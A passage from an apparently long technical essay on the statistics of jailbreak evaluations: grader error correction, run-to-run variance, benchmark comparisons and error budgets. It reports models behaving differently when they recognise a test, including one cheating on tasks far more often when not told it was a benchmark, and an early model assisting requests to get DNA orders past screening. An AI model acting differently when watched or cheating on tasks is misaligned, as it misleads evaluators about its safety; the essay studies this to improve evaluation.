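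With few labels, another option is to restrict the error rates to plausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate, the TPR and the FPR together, keeping the TPR and FPR inside ranges calculated from the labels. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error fell by up to 9%, or up to 30% when the error rates could vary with the grader's confidence. These reductions are useful, but they help less than collecting ten times as many labels would.

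Developers often want to show that a rate is below a limit, which calls for a test instead of an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate the grader would be expected to report if the true rate were at the limit, then subtracts a margin that includes the uncertainty in the TPR and FPR. For the company's data and a limit of 15%, the expected rate is 16.33% and the margin is 3.87 points at the usual 5% risk of error, which gives a threshold of 12.46%. The measured rate of 12% is below this threshold, so the model passes. It fails at a limit of 14%. With the 200 expert labels alone, it would pass at a limit of about 12%, so this grader is too weak to be worth using for the test.

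If the company adds its filter and the grader marks none of 200 responses as jailbroken, Rogan–Gladen gives (0 − 6.0)/(75 − 6.0), or −8.7%. Rounding this up to zero would hide a sign that the old error rates don't apply to the filtered responses. They clearly don't, because with an FPR of 6%, the chance of no false positives in 200 responses is about one in 200,000. Perhaps the filter's standard refusal message is easier to grade.

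The rule of three still gives an upper limit if it allows for missed successes:

upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × TPR) = 3 / (200 × 0.75) = 2%

With no successes to check, though, nobody can tell whether the TPR is still 75%. Prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid this, because if the experts find no successes among their labeled responses either, its estimate is zero with a margin of error of zero. The company could mix known successes from the unfiltered model into the responses being graded and count how many the grader catches, as long as successes that get past the filter would look similar.

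### A study that could settle the question

Timm and colleagues concluded from 600 labeled responses that their grader's errors did not affect comparisons between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that grader accuracy varied widely by model and attack. The studies used different graders and models and selected their responses differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

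To settle whether a grader's true and false positive rates hold across models and attacks, a study would need to test several current models and attacks. For each pairing, it would randomly sample both the responses the grader passed and those it failed. At least two experts would label every sampled response under the same written criterion, without knowing the model, the attack or the grader's verdict. If the rates stayed about the same across pairings, developers could measure a grader once and reuse the correction. Otherwise, they would need new labels for every new model. The researchers should hold back some labels to check whether the corrected rates predict them. If the experts disagreed with each other as much as with the grader, the researchers would need to improve the criterion before trying to improve the grader.

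The number of failed attempts needed to compare two models' FPRs depends on how small a difference matters. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 16% and 30%, as in the example of Models X and Y, it is about 140 per model. For the difference between 6% and 9%, it is about 1,200 per model.

A quicker first step would be to read a few thousand of the responses that the first classifier in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rejected. Best-of-N produced up to 10,000 responses per goal, so if 0.1% of the rejected ones were harmful, the classifier could have missed as many as ten successes per goal. That would be enough to put the attack back near the top of the ranking.

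## Why the same test gives different rates

If the company with the 12% rate repeats its test a week later with the same 200 goals, attack and grader, it might count 30 successes instead of 24. The model may have generated different responses, the grader may have judged borderline ones differently, or an attack that searches for prompts may have started from a different point. These differences are random variation around a fixed rate, and averaging repeated tests reduces them. But the provider may also have changed the model, its settings or its filters during the week. In that case the old rate applies only to the earlier version, and an average of the two results would not describe either version.

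### Unstable verdicts and stable averages

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). A language model graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of such requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance.

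Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. The risk is real for a single goal but much smaller for a success rate, because label changes in opposite directions cancel out. The least stable case was Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, where 23.6% of requests changed label across five seeds. Even if a coin toss decided the label for a quarter of all goals, the success rate over 876 goals would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points from run to run. It would be 1.8 points with 200 goals and 3.5 points with 50.

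Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the randomness. Between 5% and 12% of Larsen's requests still changed label across the five runs. Llama 3.1 8B wrote exactly the same text every time for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding. A graphics chip can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the rounded total slightly. That small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the response then follows from that token.

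The grader also caused some of these changes. Qwen 2.5 wrote five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but for 9 of those requests the grader did not give all five the same label. So at least 9 of the model's 81 label changes at temperature 0 came from the grader alone.

Commercial models vary in the same way. Researchers at the chip company Qualcomm sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Claude models at temperature 0 (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026, *The Great Pretender*). The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. Different wording rarely changes the label, though. Qwen 2.5's text varied on more than 80% of requests, but the label changed on only 9%.

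### More goals or more repeats

Let p again be a goal's chance of success per attempt, and let m be its average over all goals. The variance of a single verdict then has two parts:

m(1 − m) = B + W

B is the variance of p between goals, which is large when some goals are much easier than others. W is the average of p(1 − p), the variation within a goal from one attempt to the next. With n goals and K attempts on each,

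variance of the estimated one-attempt rate = (B + W/K) / n

A rerun on the same goals varies only by the second part, W/(nK).

Testers can measure W by running the test twice. The verdicts from two attempts on a goal differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so W is half the share of goals whose verdicts differ. If 21 of the company's 200 goals changed verdict, W would be about 0.053. At a rate of 12%, m(1 − m) is 0.106, which leaves about 0.053 for B. The table shows the standard deviations that different designs would achieve in this case.

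| Design | Responses | Variation between reruns on the same goals | Error in the rate for the wider pool of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 goals, 1 attempt each | 200 | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 200 goals, 5 attempts each | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 200 goals, 100 attempts each | 20,000 | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 goals, 1 attempt each | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |

With 100 attempts per goal, the company would get almost the same rate every time it ran the test. Its estimate for the wider pool would still be less accurate than one from 1,000 goals with a single attempt each, which would take only a twentieth of the responses. For a fixed number of responses, adding new goals always gives a more accurate estimate of the one-attempt rate than repeating old ones, as long as the new goals are as good as the old ones and not near-duplicates.

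Repeats become worthwhile when goals are expensive to write and check. The best number of attempts per goal is then

K = √[(cost of a new goal / cost of an attempt) × (W/B)]

If a new goal costs 25 times as much as an attempt and W equals B, the best K is 5. Repeating attempts is also right when the company cares only about these 200 goals, for example to check whether a patch worked on them, because B then no longer matters. Larsen's advice to collect at least three responses per request makes sense for deciding which individual requests a model refuses.

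### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues tried to measure the sources of variation in actual jailbreak tests. They ran four attacks against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One attack, Best-of-N, tries many random variations of each request. Two others use a language model to rewrite the prompt, and the fourth builds up to the request over a conversation. Two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, graded the responses. The researchers used five random seeds and reported results for 11 combinations of attack, model and grader.

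One consistency metric counts a jailbreak as successful only if the grader returns a harmful verdict all k times it is run. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points, including a drop from 96% to 80% for one of the rewriting attacks. Setting the grader's temperature to 0 eliminated the drop in every combination, so randomness in the grading caused all of it. Raising the grader's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the rates by 15 to 54 points. The conversation attack had the largest drop, from 86% to 32% with ten verdicts required.

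Changing the target model's temperature moved the rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. Rates usually differed between seeds by 20 points or less, but the difference reached 50 points for Best-of-N with the larger grader.

These figures come from very few goals. According to the results section, the test set had ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. But an appendix gives 1,000 prompts as the basis for the confidence intervals, which is hard to reconcile with a test set drawn from JailbreakBench's 100 goals. The four success rates quoted above are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with running ten goals with five seeds each. With so few goals, a 20-point spread between seeds is unsurprising. If each of the ten goals had an independent 80% chance of success, the highest and lowest of five runs would differ by about 28 points on average.

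The paper also describes the effect of the grader's temperature in two ways. In the introduction, a higher temperature inflates the single-verdict rate by up to 54 points, but in the results section, the rate falls by the same amount. Requiring ten verdicts to agree would be expected to lower the rate. If each response judged harmful at temperature 0 had a 91% chance of a harmful verdict at temperature 1, about 39% of them would get ten harmful verdicts in a row, and the rate would drop from 86% to roughly 33%. With one verdict per response, it would drop only to 78%. Requiring ten verdicts could therefore account for most of the 54 points.

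Requiring all k trials to succeed changes what the rate measures. A response with an 80% chance of a harmful verdict has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of ten in a row, or about 11%. As k grows, the metric approaches the share of goals on which a harmful verdict is certain, the opposite extreme from the within-K rate. Random grading makes the single-verdict rate noisy but doesn't raise its average, although Monteuuis and colleagues call that rate biased upward. Taking a majority of ten verdicts would reduce the noise with much less distortion, since the same response would pass 97% of the time. Setting the grader's temperature to 0 would take even less compute and make the verdicts repeatable, but it wouldn't fix incorrect ones.

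The metric also seems to be a poor measure of whether an attack works reliably. An attacker who wants a prompt that works every time needs it to work when the target model writes new responses. The rates at grader temperature 0 did not fall at all, so the ten trials were apparently ten gradings of one response. If the model had written a new response for each trial, some would probably have failed even with a deterministic grader.

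A nested design would separate the sources of variation. For each of 200 goals, testers would run the attack's search twice, draw two responses to each final prompt and grade each response twice, for a total of 800 responses and 1,600 verdicts. Suppose two gradings of the same response disagree 4% of the time, two responses to the same prompt 10% of the time, and two separate searches 16% of the time. Halving these rates gives variances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. Each includes the variance from the steps after it, so subtracting leaves 0.02 from grading, 0.03 from the model's sampling and 0.03 from the search. A laboratory could use these figures to decide whether to add gradings, responses or searches.

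### Settings, filters and updates

Changes to the service can affect the measured rate far more than seeds do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations of an OpenAI model. With the biology filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, also with the filters off. The versions with production filters refused every request throughout, so a test of the full service would not have shown the change in the model.

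The requests involved no jailbreak, and the early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, so a 2.1% refusal rate does not mean that 97.9% of responses were harmful. Still, the difference between the two versions is many times larger than rerunning the test could plausibly produce.

Test settings don't always match a user's. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens there, and its capability tests at the highest. The refusal rates may not hold at higher settings. OpenAI also treats accounts it judges to be higher risk differently. If a tester sends hundreds of harmful prompts from one account, that account might move into the higher-risk group partway through the test, and the results would then depend on the order of the prompts.

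Providers also update models without renaming them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents an October update to two models that kept their names, so a jailbreak rate for "GPT-6 Sol" is hard to interpret without the test date. OpenAI announced that update, but outsiders can detect an unannounced one only by repeating the same test. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of how refusals change over time in hosted models.

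Researchers could run such a study simply by sending the same goals every week to a hosted model and to an open model on their own computers. The open model's weights stay fixed, so changes in its rate would show how much variation to expect from sampling and grading. With the company's 200 goals and one attempt on each, the rates from two dates would have to differ by about 4.5 percentage points to be distinguishable from rerun noise. With five attempts per goal, a difference of 2 points would be enough.

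### Models that recognize a test

People sometimes behave differently when they know that researchers are watching, and a model may respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test. How much this distorts a jailbreak rate depends on two differences:

rate in the test − rate in use = (share recognized in the test − share recognized in use) × (rate when recognized − rate when not)

Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time when the model's reasoning treats the request as a test and 30% of the time otherwise. If the model treats 40% of attempts as tests during testing and 10% in real use, the measured success rate is 22% and the rate in real use is 28%. Models probably treat some real jailbreak attempts as tests, because an attacker who copies an artificial-looking prompt from a forum sends the same text as a tester does.

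In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) drew 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts and searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it described a test of its abilities and 79.8% when it described a test of its safety. The overall refusal rate was 44.7%. If thinking about a test caused all the extra refusals and real requests never looked like tests, the model would refuse 10 percentage points less often in real use than in the test. The researchers had picked the prompts that produced the most mentions of testing, so the difference on an ordinary test set would probably be smaller.

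The link between refusals and remarks about testing may not be causal, since a blatantly harmful prompt could cause both. To check, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about being tested into reasoning that had not mentioned it. Ten of the 11 sentences shifted compliance in the direction they had predicted. However, the paper is inconsistent about the safety sentences, which raise compliance in one passage and refusals in another, so the direction of their effect is unclear.

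Other experiments also gave conflicting results on how much it matters when a model says it is being tested. Bharadwaj summarizes work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which concluded that such statements inflate measured safety. Jonnalagadda (2026) cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing them had limited effect on open models.

An experiment that suppresses a model's recognition of tests can also weaken its refusals directly, and the resulting drop then overstates how much refusals depend on the model thinking it is in a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in the model QwQ-32B. The researchers found the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at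 their usual level for other text. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused less often, even in responses that would not have mentioned a test anyway. The loss of these mentions accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, which the researchers could restore without bringing the mentions back.

The share of model responses that mention testing varies greatly with the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of responses from six open models on one benchmark. With Zhuang and Aranguri's selected prompts, about a third of Qwen3-32B's responses mentioned it. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that Kimi-K3's reasoning in a biosecurity refusal test referred to a grader that did not exist.

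The leading commercial models seem to be recognizing tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (discussed in detail in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The card also reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its new models after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Neither finding shows whether GPT-6.2 Astra refuses more often when it identifies a test in its reasoning. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) says Anthropic's reviewers judged that recognizing a test had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema objects that this figure doesn't show the direction or size of the effect.

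Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change how often it cheats on a task. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark, and its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results as tentative, and they may not apply to compliance with harmful requests.

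The same method would work for jailbreaks. A provider could take harmful requests from its logs, keep the surrounding conversation, and add a line about a benchmark to a random half of them. If the line changed the jailbreak rate, the model's responses would depend on whether a prompt looks like a test. To detect a difference between 12% and 17% with 80% power, the provider would need about 770 requests in each half. A null result would be weaker evidence, because the model might already treat the requests without the line as tests. The provider could check for this by comparing the model's internal signs of recognizing a test across both halves and ordinary traffic.

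## What benchmarks and developers report

Readers can estimate most of the errors described so far if they know how many goals and attempts a test used, how often its grader was wrong, and whether the provider's filters were in place. Current benchmarks differ widely in what they disclose, and even two versions of the same benchmark can give very different results. Supporters of shared benchmarks expect a standard test to supply these details and make rates comparable.

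### Four older test sets

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that developers who reported safety results each chose a different, narrow set of tests. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024. To address this, they ran 24 models on the same five benchmarks, including HarmBench.

Each of the four best-known prompt sets fixed a different problem. AdvBench, with 520 goals, gave researchers a common list of requests, but each paper still used its own grader. HarmBench, with 400 text goals and 110 others, added a common grader and a standard set of attacks. StrongREJECT, with 313 goals, dealt with responses that don't refuse but give no real help. JailbreakBench has only 100 goals, but its public archive of attack prompts lets researchers rerun an attack exactly.

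All four benchmarks are still useful for comparing attacks on open models and for checking whether an update has weakened a model's refusals. Because their goals are public, their results are poor evidence of how well a new model resists jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues cite a review that found that most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately.

### Nine instruments compared

The table lists these four with five newer instruments. MLCommons released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. On December 2, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on Gray Swan's new Frontier Hazard Tracker. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that covers 56 models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test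 of six models by Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. The last row is FAR.AI's leaderboard. A dash marks a missing entry in the table and doesn't imply that the maker has kept the detail secret.

| Instrument | Goals | Attacks | Attempts | Grader and checks on it | Intervals | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520, public | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice |
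| HarmBench | 510, public | 18 in the original study | One per test case | Trained classifier, tested on awkward cases | — | User's choice |
| StrongREJECT | 313, public | User's choice | User's choice | Rubric or trained classifier; in one study, people confirmed 22% of the classifier's successes | User's choice | User's choice |
| JailbreakBench | 100, public, some from older sets | Submitted by researchers | — | Language model, checked against human labels | — | User's choice |
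| MLCommons 1.0 | 264, from about 12,000 public prompts | 11, undisclosed | One per prompt | Several language models; missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses | None | Open models on a commercial host |
| Gray Swan, chemical and biological misuse | Private | Single-turn and multi-turn | One | — | — | — |
| Artificial Analysis | Five test sets, four of them public | Common techniques | — | — | — | Closed models through their own services; open models run locally without added filters |
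| Scale AI, cyber misuse | 1,849, written by people | 20 tactics | — | Language model | — | — |
| FAR.AI | 360 | 1,500 variants | One per variant and goal | Language model; missed 34% of successes on biological goals in an early check | 95% | Four closed models |

### The MLCommons Resilience Gap

In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, the average rate of unsafe responses across eight open-weight models rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 points. MLCommons had reported a gap of 19.81 points for version 0.5.

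Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress in safety, because the models, goals, attacks and grader all changed between versions. The choice of models alone could explain most of the difference. The three models with up to 31 billion parameters had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result, so the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero. Even the 21 points may be too high, because the researchers had used one of the three smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help generate one of the attacks and to choose the attacks' settings.

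The two versions can't be compared model by model either, because MLCommons published the version 0.5 results without naming the models. None of those 39 models had a better grade under attack than without one. In version 1.0, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

Some of the comparisons use small samples. Each of the 11 kinds of harm has 24 goals, so there are 192 baseline responses per kind across eight models. The baseline rate for violent crimes, 1.56%, therefore represents three unsafe responses, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.5%. For a single model and kind of harm, changing one verdict changes the baseline rate by 4.2 percentage points. MLCommons has withheld results at that level until it can publish them with margins of error.

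### False positives that exceed the measured rate

MLCommons, unlike most benchmark makers, publishes its grader's error rates, but they can't be right for the benchmark's own responses. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe responses, and a higher share of real violations, should flag at least 37.9% of all responses on average, but the measured rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the second figure gives −42%.

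Maple and colleagues estimated the error rates on 859 labeled responses to 15 prompts. That set probably contained more confusing responses and fewer plain refusals than the benchmark. Nine people labeled the first 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was a violation, with a reliability of 0.88. They agreed less on the two scores that determine the verdict, which rate how far a response treats the harm as acceptable (0.54) and how much practical help it gives (0.63). A single reviewer labeled the other 819.

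The Resilience Gap cancels out grading errors only if they are the same with and without an attack. Maple and colleagues say that responses to attacks are harder to grade, so the errors probably differ. Suppose that 8% of responses were truly unsafe in both conditions, meaning the attacks had no effect. If the grader caught 83.6% of the unsafe responses, and wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses without an attack and 13% with one, the measured rates would be 11.3% and 18.6%, almost exactly what MLCommons reported. The attacks probably did have some effect, but the published figures don't show how much of the gap is real.

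False positives might also explain why the rates under attack are so similar across kinds of harm. Baseline rates range from 1.56% to 20.31%, but rates under attack range only from 14.78% to 22.66%. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have the most effect where models normally refuse most, which is plausible. But a grader that wrongly flagged a fixed share of responses to attacks would also keep every category's rate from falling below that share.

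MLCommons grades each model on its unsafe-response rate divided by that of a reference model. Maple and colleagues expect this to offset errors that affect all models equally, but a constant error cancels out when rates are subtracted, not when they are divided. Suppose the reference model has a true rate of 2% and another model has 8%. A grader with a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 10% would report about 11.5% and 15.9%. The second model would be graded Poor on the true ratio of 4, but Good on the measured ratio of 1.4.

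### Gray Swan's one-attempt rates

Gray Swan writes its own test items and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. Its tracker draws on attacks that skilled people have recently found to work in its public contests. The tracker reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards, covering 54 models for chemical misuse and 54 for biological misuse.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
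|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

At these one-attempt rates, the chance that at least one of ten attempts on a biological goal succeeds would be up to 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra and up to 47% for Gemini 4 Neon.

The tracker's front page gives these percentages without sample sizes. Detecting a difference between 1.4% and 2.3% with 80% power would take about 3,500 independent attempts per model, so readers need the number of attempts before they conclude that Astra is safer than Sol. The rates also may not be comparable with the per-message rates from Gray Swan's contests, since an attempt in the benchmark can presumably be a whole conversation.

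### How access changes a comparison

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, so it measures more than resistance to jailbreaks. It gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests. If it didn't count answers to harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

The weights can decide which model scores higher. Suppose a score is a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests and one-third on answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 88.7, while one that refuses 90% and answers 95% scores 91.7. If refusals had 80% of the weight, the first model would lead by 92.4 to 91.0. Readers cannot work out a jailbreak rate from such a score.

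Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters. It runs open models on its own computers without safety classifiers. It does this to imitate a motivated attacker, who can't switch off a provider's filter but can run an open model without one.

The difference in access can have a large effect. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes results in which a filter blocked 40% of all tasks before they reached the model and the model itself refused another 20%, so the service as a whole refused 60%. Without the filter, the model might have refused as few as 20% of the tasks, if it complied with all the blocked ones, or as many as 60%, if it refused them all. An open model with the same training could therefore have a refusal rate up to 40 percentage points lower when tested without a filter.

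Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on what the test is meant to estimate. Someone who wants to know which models a criminal could misuse should test them as a criminal would find them. A company that plans to run an open model behind its own filter needs to test the two together. A researcher who wants to compare how well two developers trained their models to refuse needs both models without filters, which for a closed model requires the developer's help. SecureBio had such access in April 2026, when it tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological filter switched off. The distinction is also standard in policy work. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* separates safeguards built into a model during training from the monitoring and access controls that developers add when they deploy it.

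Even without filters, an open model in its original form may look safer than the version an attacker would use. In a pilot benchmark described by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, "abliterated" models, which people have altered to remove their refusals, had almost no safeguards left.

Access also determines how much of the output a grader sees. The cloud company Ubicloud found that open models sometimes refused in their visible answer but included the disallowed content in their written reasoning. A test that grades only the answer counts this as a pass, although anyone who runs the model can read the reasoning too.

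Results for closed services also go out of date faster. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that providers keep modifying their safeguards. A leaderboard therefore needs a test date for each closed model.

### What developers disclose

Developers hold the raw results of their own tests and could easily publish the counts. Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, from the GPT-4 technical report to the system card for Claude Opus 4. Only one harm rate in the nine documents came with an exact numerator and denominator, presumably the Claude 2 result of 4 prompts out of 328. None of the documents gave the information on clustering that readers need to interpret such a count.

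Kaur calls this review preliminary, and some later documents disclose more. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives successes, attempts and scenarios for some of its prompt injection tests. It reports two successes in 2,800 attempts on computer use, from which readers can calculate a 95% interval of about 0.01% to 0.26%. That interval is too narrow because it ignores clustering by scenario, a problem readers can identify from what the card discloses.

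Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a test that found no harmful responses. The fields include the numbers of trials, harmful responses and responses per prompt, and the correlation within groups of prompts. Kaur says laboratories already have all the data they need to fill in the template. They do have the counts, but probably not the success rates it requests for an unsafe reference model and an acceptable one.

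The template has no field for the grader's error rates, a serious omission because a grader that misses most successful jailbreaks can make an unsafe model look safe. It should also have fields for the access route, including any filters, and the test date. With these additions, developers could fill in the basic fields now and leave the harder ones blank until they have run the extra tests. Kaur also wants developers to state in advance which harms they will test and what result would change their decision, so that they can't choose a convenient standard afterwards.

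*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a shared system for rating each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use. These ratings would help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but they wouldn't show how often attacks succeed.

### Whether the instruments agree

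Results disagree most clearly for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain that FAR.AI tested, including with a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor. In the MLCommons benchmark, the same model gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not attacked.

Both results can be correct. If one of the 11 MLCommons attacks succeeded on every goal and the other ten never did, the average rate under attack would be 9.1%. A model with a baseline rate of 11.08%, the average for the eight models, would then have a negative Resilience Gap even though one attack always works. A buyer who saw only the Resilience Gap could badly misjudge DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

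Rankings agree somewhat better, but the evidence is limited. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests ranked the three models above in the same order, but this would happen by chance one time in six. OpenAI's models also did better than Google's in both Gray Swan's tests and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. However, the two sets of tests covered different generations of models, and rankings of only two developers would agree by chance half the time.

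Closed models also do better than open ones in several other tests. Oathout and colleagues report that in Scale AI's test, the worst model, which was open, produced violations on 44% of prompts, while every leading closed model did so on less than 16%. The test used 1,849 prompts, so sampling error is only about 2 points, too small to explain the gap. Whitehead reports that open models also did worst in Gray Swan's tests of models acting as autonomous agents. But if closed models were tested through filtered services and open ones without filters, these results share the same bias, and their agreement doesn't show that closed models have better training.

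The instruments aren't fully independent either. Gray Swan and Scale AI both supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with its index, and one of the index's five tests is a version of Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark. Scale AI wrote more than 1,010 prompts for FORTRESS and made 500 of them public. Shared definitions of harm make results easier to compare, but a mistake in a definition will affect every instrument that uses it.

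So far, standardization has produced fairly stable rankings only where most of the test stayed the same, as when Ehghaghi and colleagues changed only the goals. Nobody seems to have shown that rankings agree as well across tests that different teams built separately, and the jailbreak rates from those tests clearly differ.

Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis could now test how well their rankings agree, since each covers more than 50 models, probably including many of the same ones. If 30 models appeared in both and the rank correlation were 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 0.9. They would need to calculate the correlation separately for open and closed models. If both ranked 15 closed models above 15 open ones but ordered the models within each group at random, the overall correlation would still be about 0.75.

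## An error budget for a jailbreak rate

Even if a benchmark disclosed all of these details, readers would still have to work out how its errors add up. An error budget is a table that lists the size of each source of error, so readers can see the total and the largest part. There seems to be no established error budget for jailbreak rates. The one below combines methods that statisticians have used for decades, and another analyst could reasonably divide the errors differently.

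### Budgets in surveys and in measurement science

Survey designers use error budgets to decide how to spend money. Suppose a poll has a random error of 1.5 percentage points and a bias of 3 points because some households never reply. Its root mean squared error is √(1.5² + 3²), or 3.4 points. Doubling the sample would lower this to 3.2 points. If the same money paid for repeat visits that cut the bias to 2 points, it would fall to 2.5 points. Designers rarely know the bias this well, but even a rough estimate can show that more interviews would be a poor use of money.

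Laboratories that calibrate instruments draw up similar tables, called uncertainty budgets. Each line gives the standard deviation of one input and a sensitivity, which is how far the final result moves when that input changes by one unit. Multiplying the two gives the line's contribution. If the errors are independent, the laboratory finds the total by squaring the contributions, adding them and taking the square root. For example, if scatter in a scale's readings contributes 3 grams and its calibration contributes 4 grams, the total is 5 grams. Removing the scatter would only reduce the total to 4 grams.

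Calibration laboratories also correct for known biases and add a line to the budget for the uncertainty of each correction. A jailbreak budget can treat the grader's mistakes the same way.

### A budget for one model

Suppose a company makes one attempt on each of 300 goals, and its grader counts 36 successes, or 12%. The goals form 60 families of five similar requests, and results within a family have a correlation (ρ) of 0.2. This clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by 1.8 (the design effect), so the test is about as informative as one with 167 unrelated goals.

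Experts have also labeled 100 real successes and 200 real failures from the same model under the same attacks. The grader passed 85 of the successes and 10 of the failures, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 85% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which removes the average effect of these mistakes, gives

corrected rate = (12 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 8.75%

Chen and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a rate corrected in this way. Let p be the measured rate, α the corrected rate and n the equivalent number of unrelated goals. Adapted to clustered goals, the formula becomes

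variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × variance of FPR + α² × variance of TPR] / (TPR − FPR)²

For the company's test, this gives a standard deviation of 3.6 points and a 95% margin of 7.1 points.

The budget needs another line if something can shift the results of a whole run, such as a temporary change in how the provider routes requests. This line should exclude randomness in the model's individual responses, which the p(1 − p)/n term already covers. The company could estimate the size of run-wide shifts by repeating the test on several days. Suppose the corrected rate has a standard deviation of 2.6 points from day to day, and the randomness of individual responses alone would produce 1.7 points. Run-wide shifts then have a standard deviation of √(2.6² − 1.7²), or about 2 points, and including them raises the margin to 8.1 points.

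| Source of error | Standard deviation of the input | Sensitivity | Contribution | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of goals and randomness of responses | 2.5 points | 1.25 | 3.1 points | 58% |
| Run-wide shifts | 2.0 points | 1 | 2.0 points | 23% |
| False positive rate | 1.5 points | 1.14 | 1.8 points | 18% |
| True positive rate | 3.6 points | 0.11 | 0.4 points | 1% |
| Total | | | 4.1 points | 100% |

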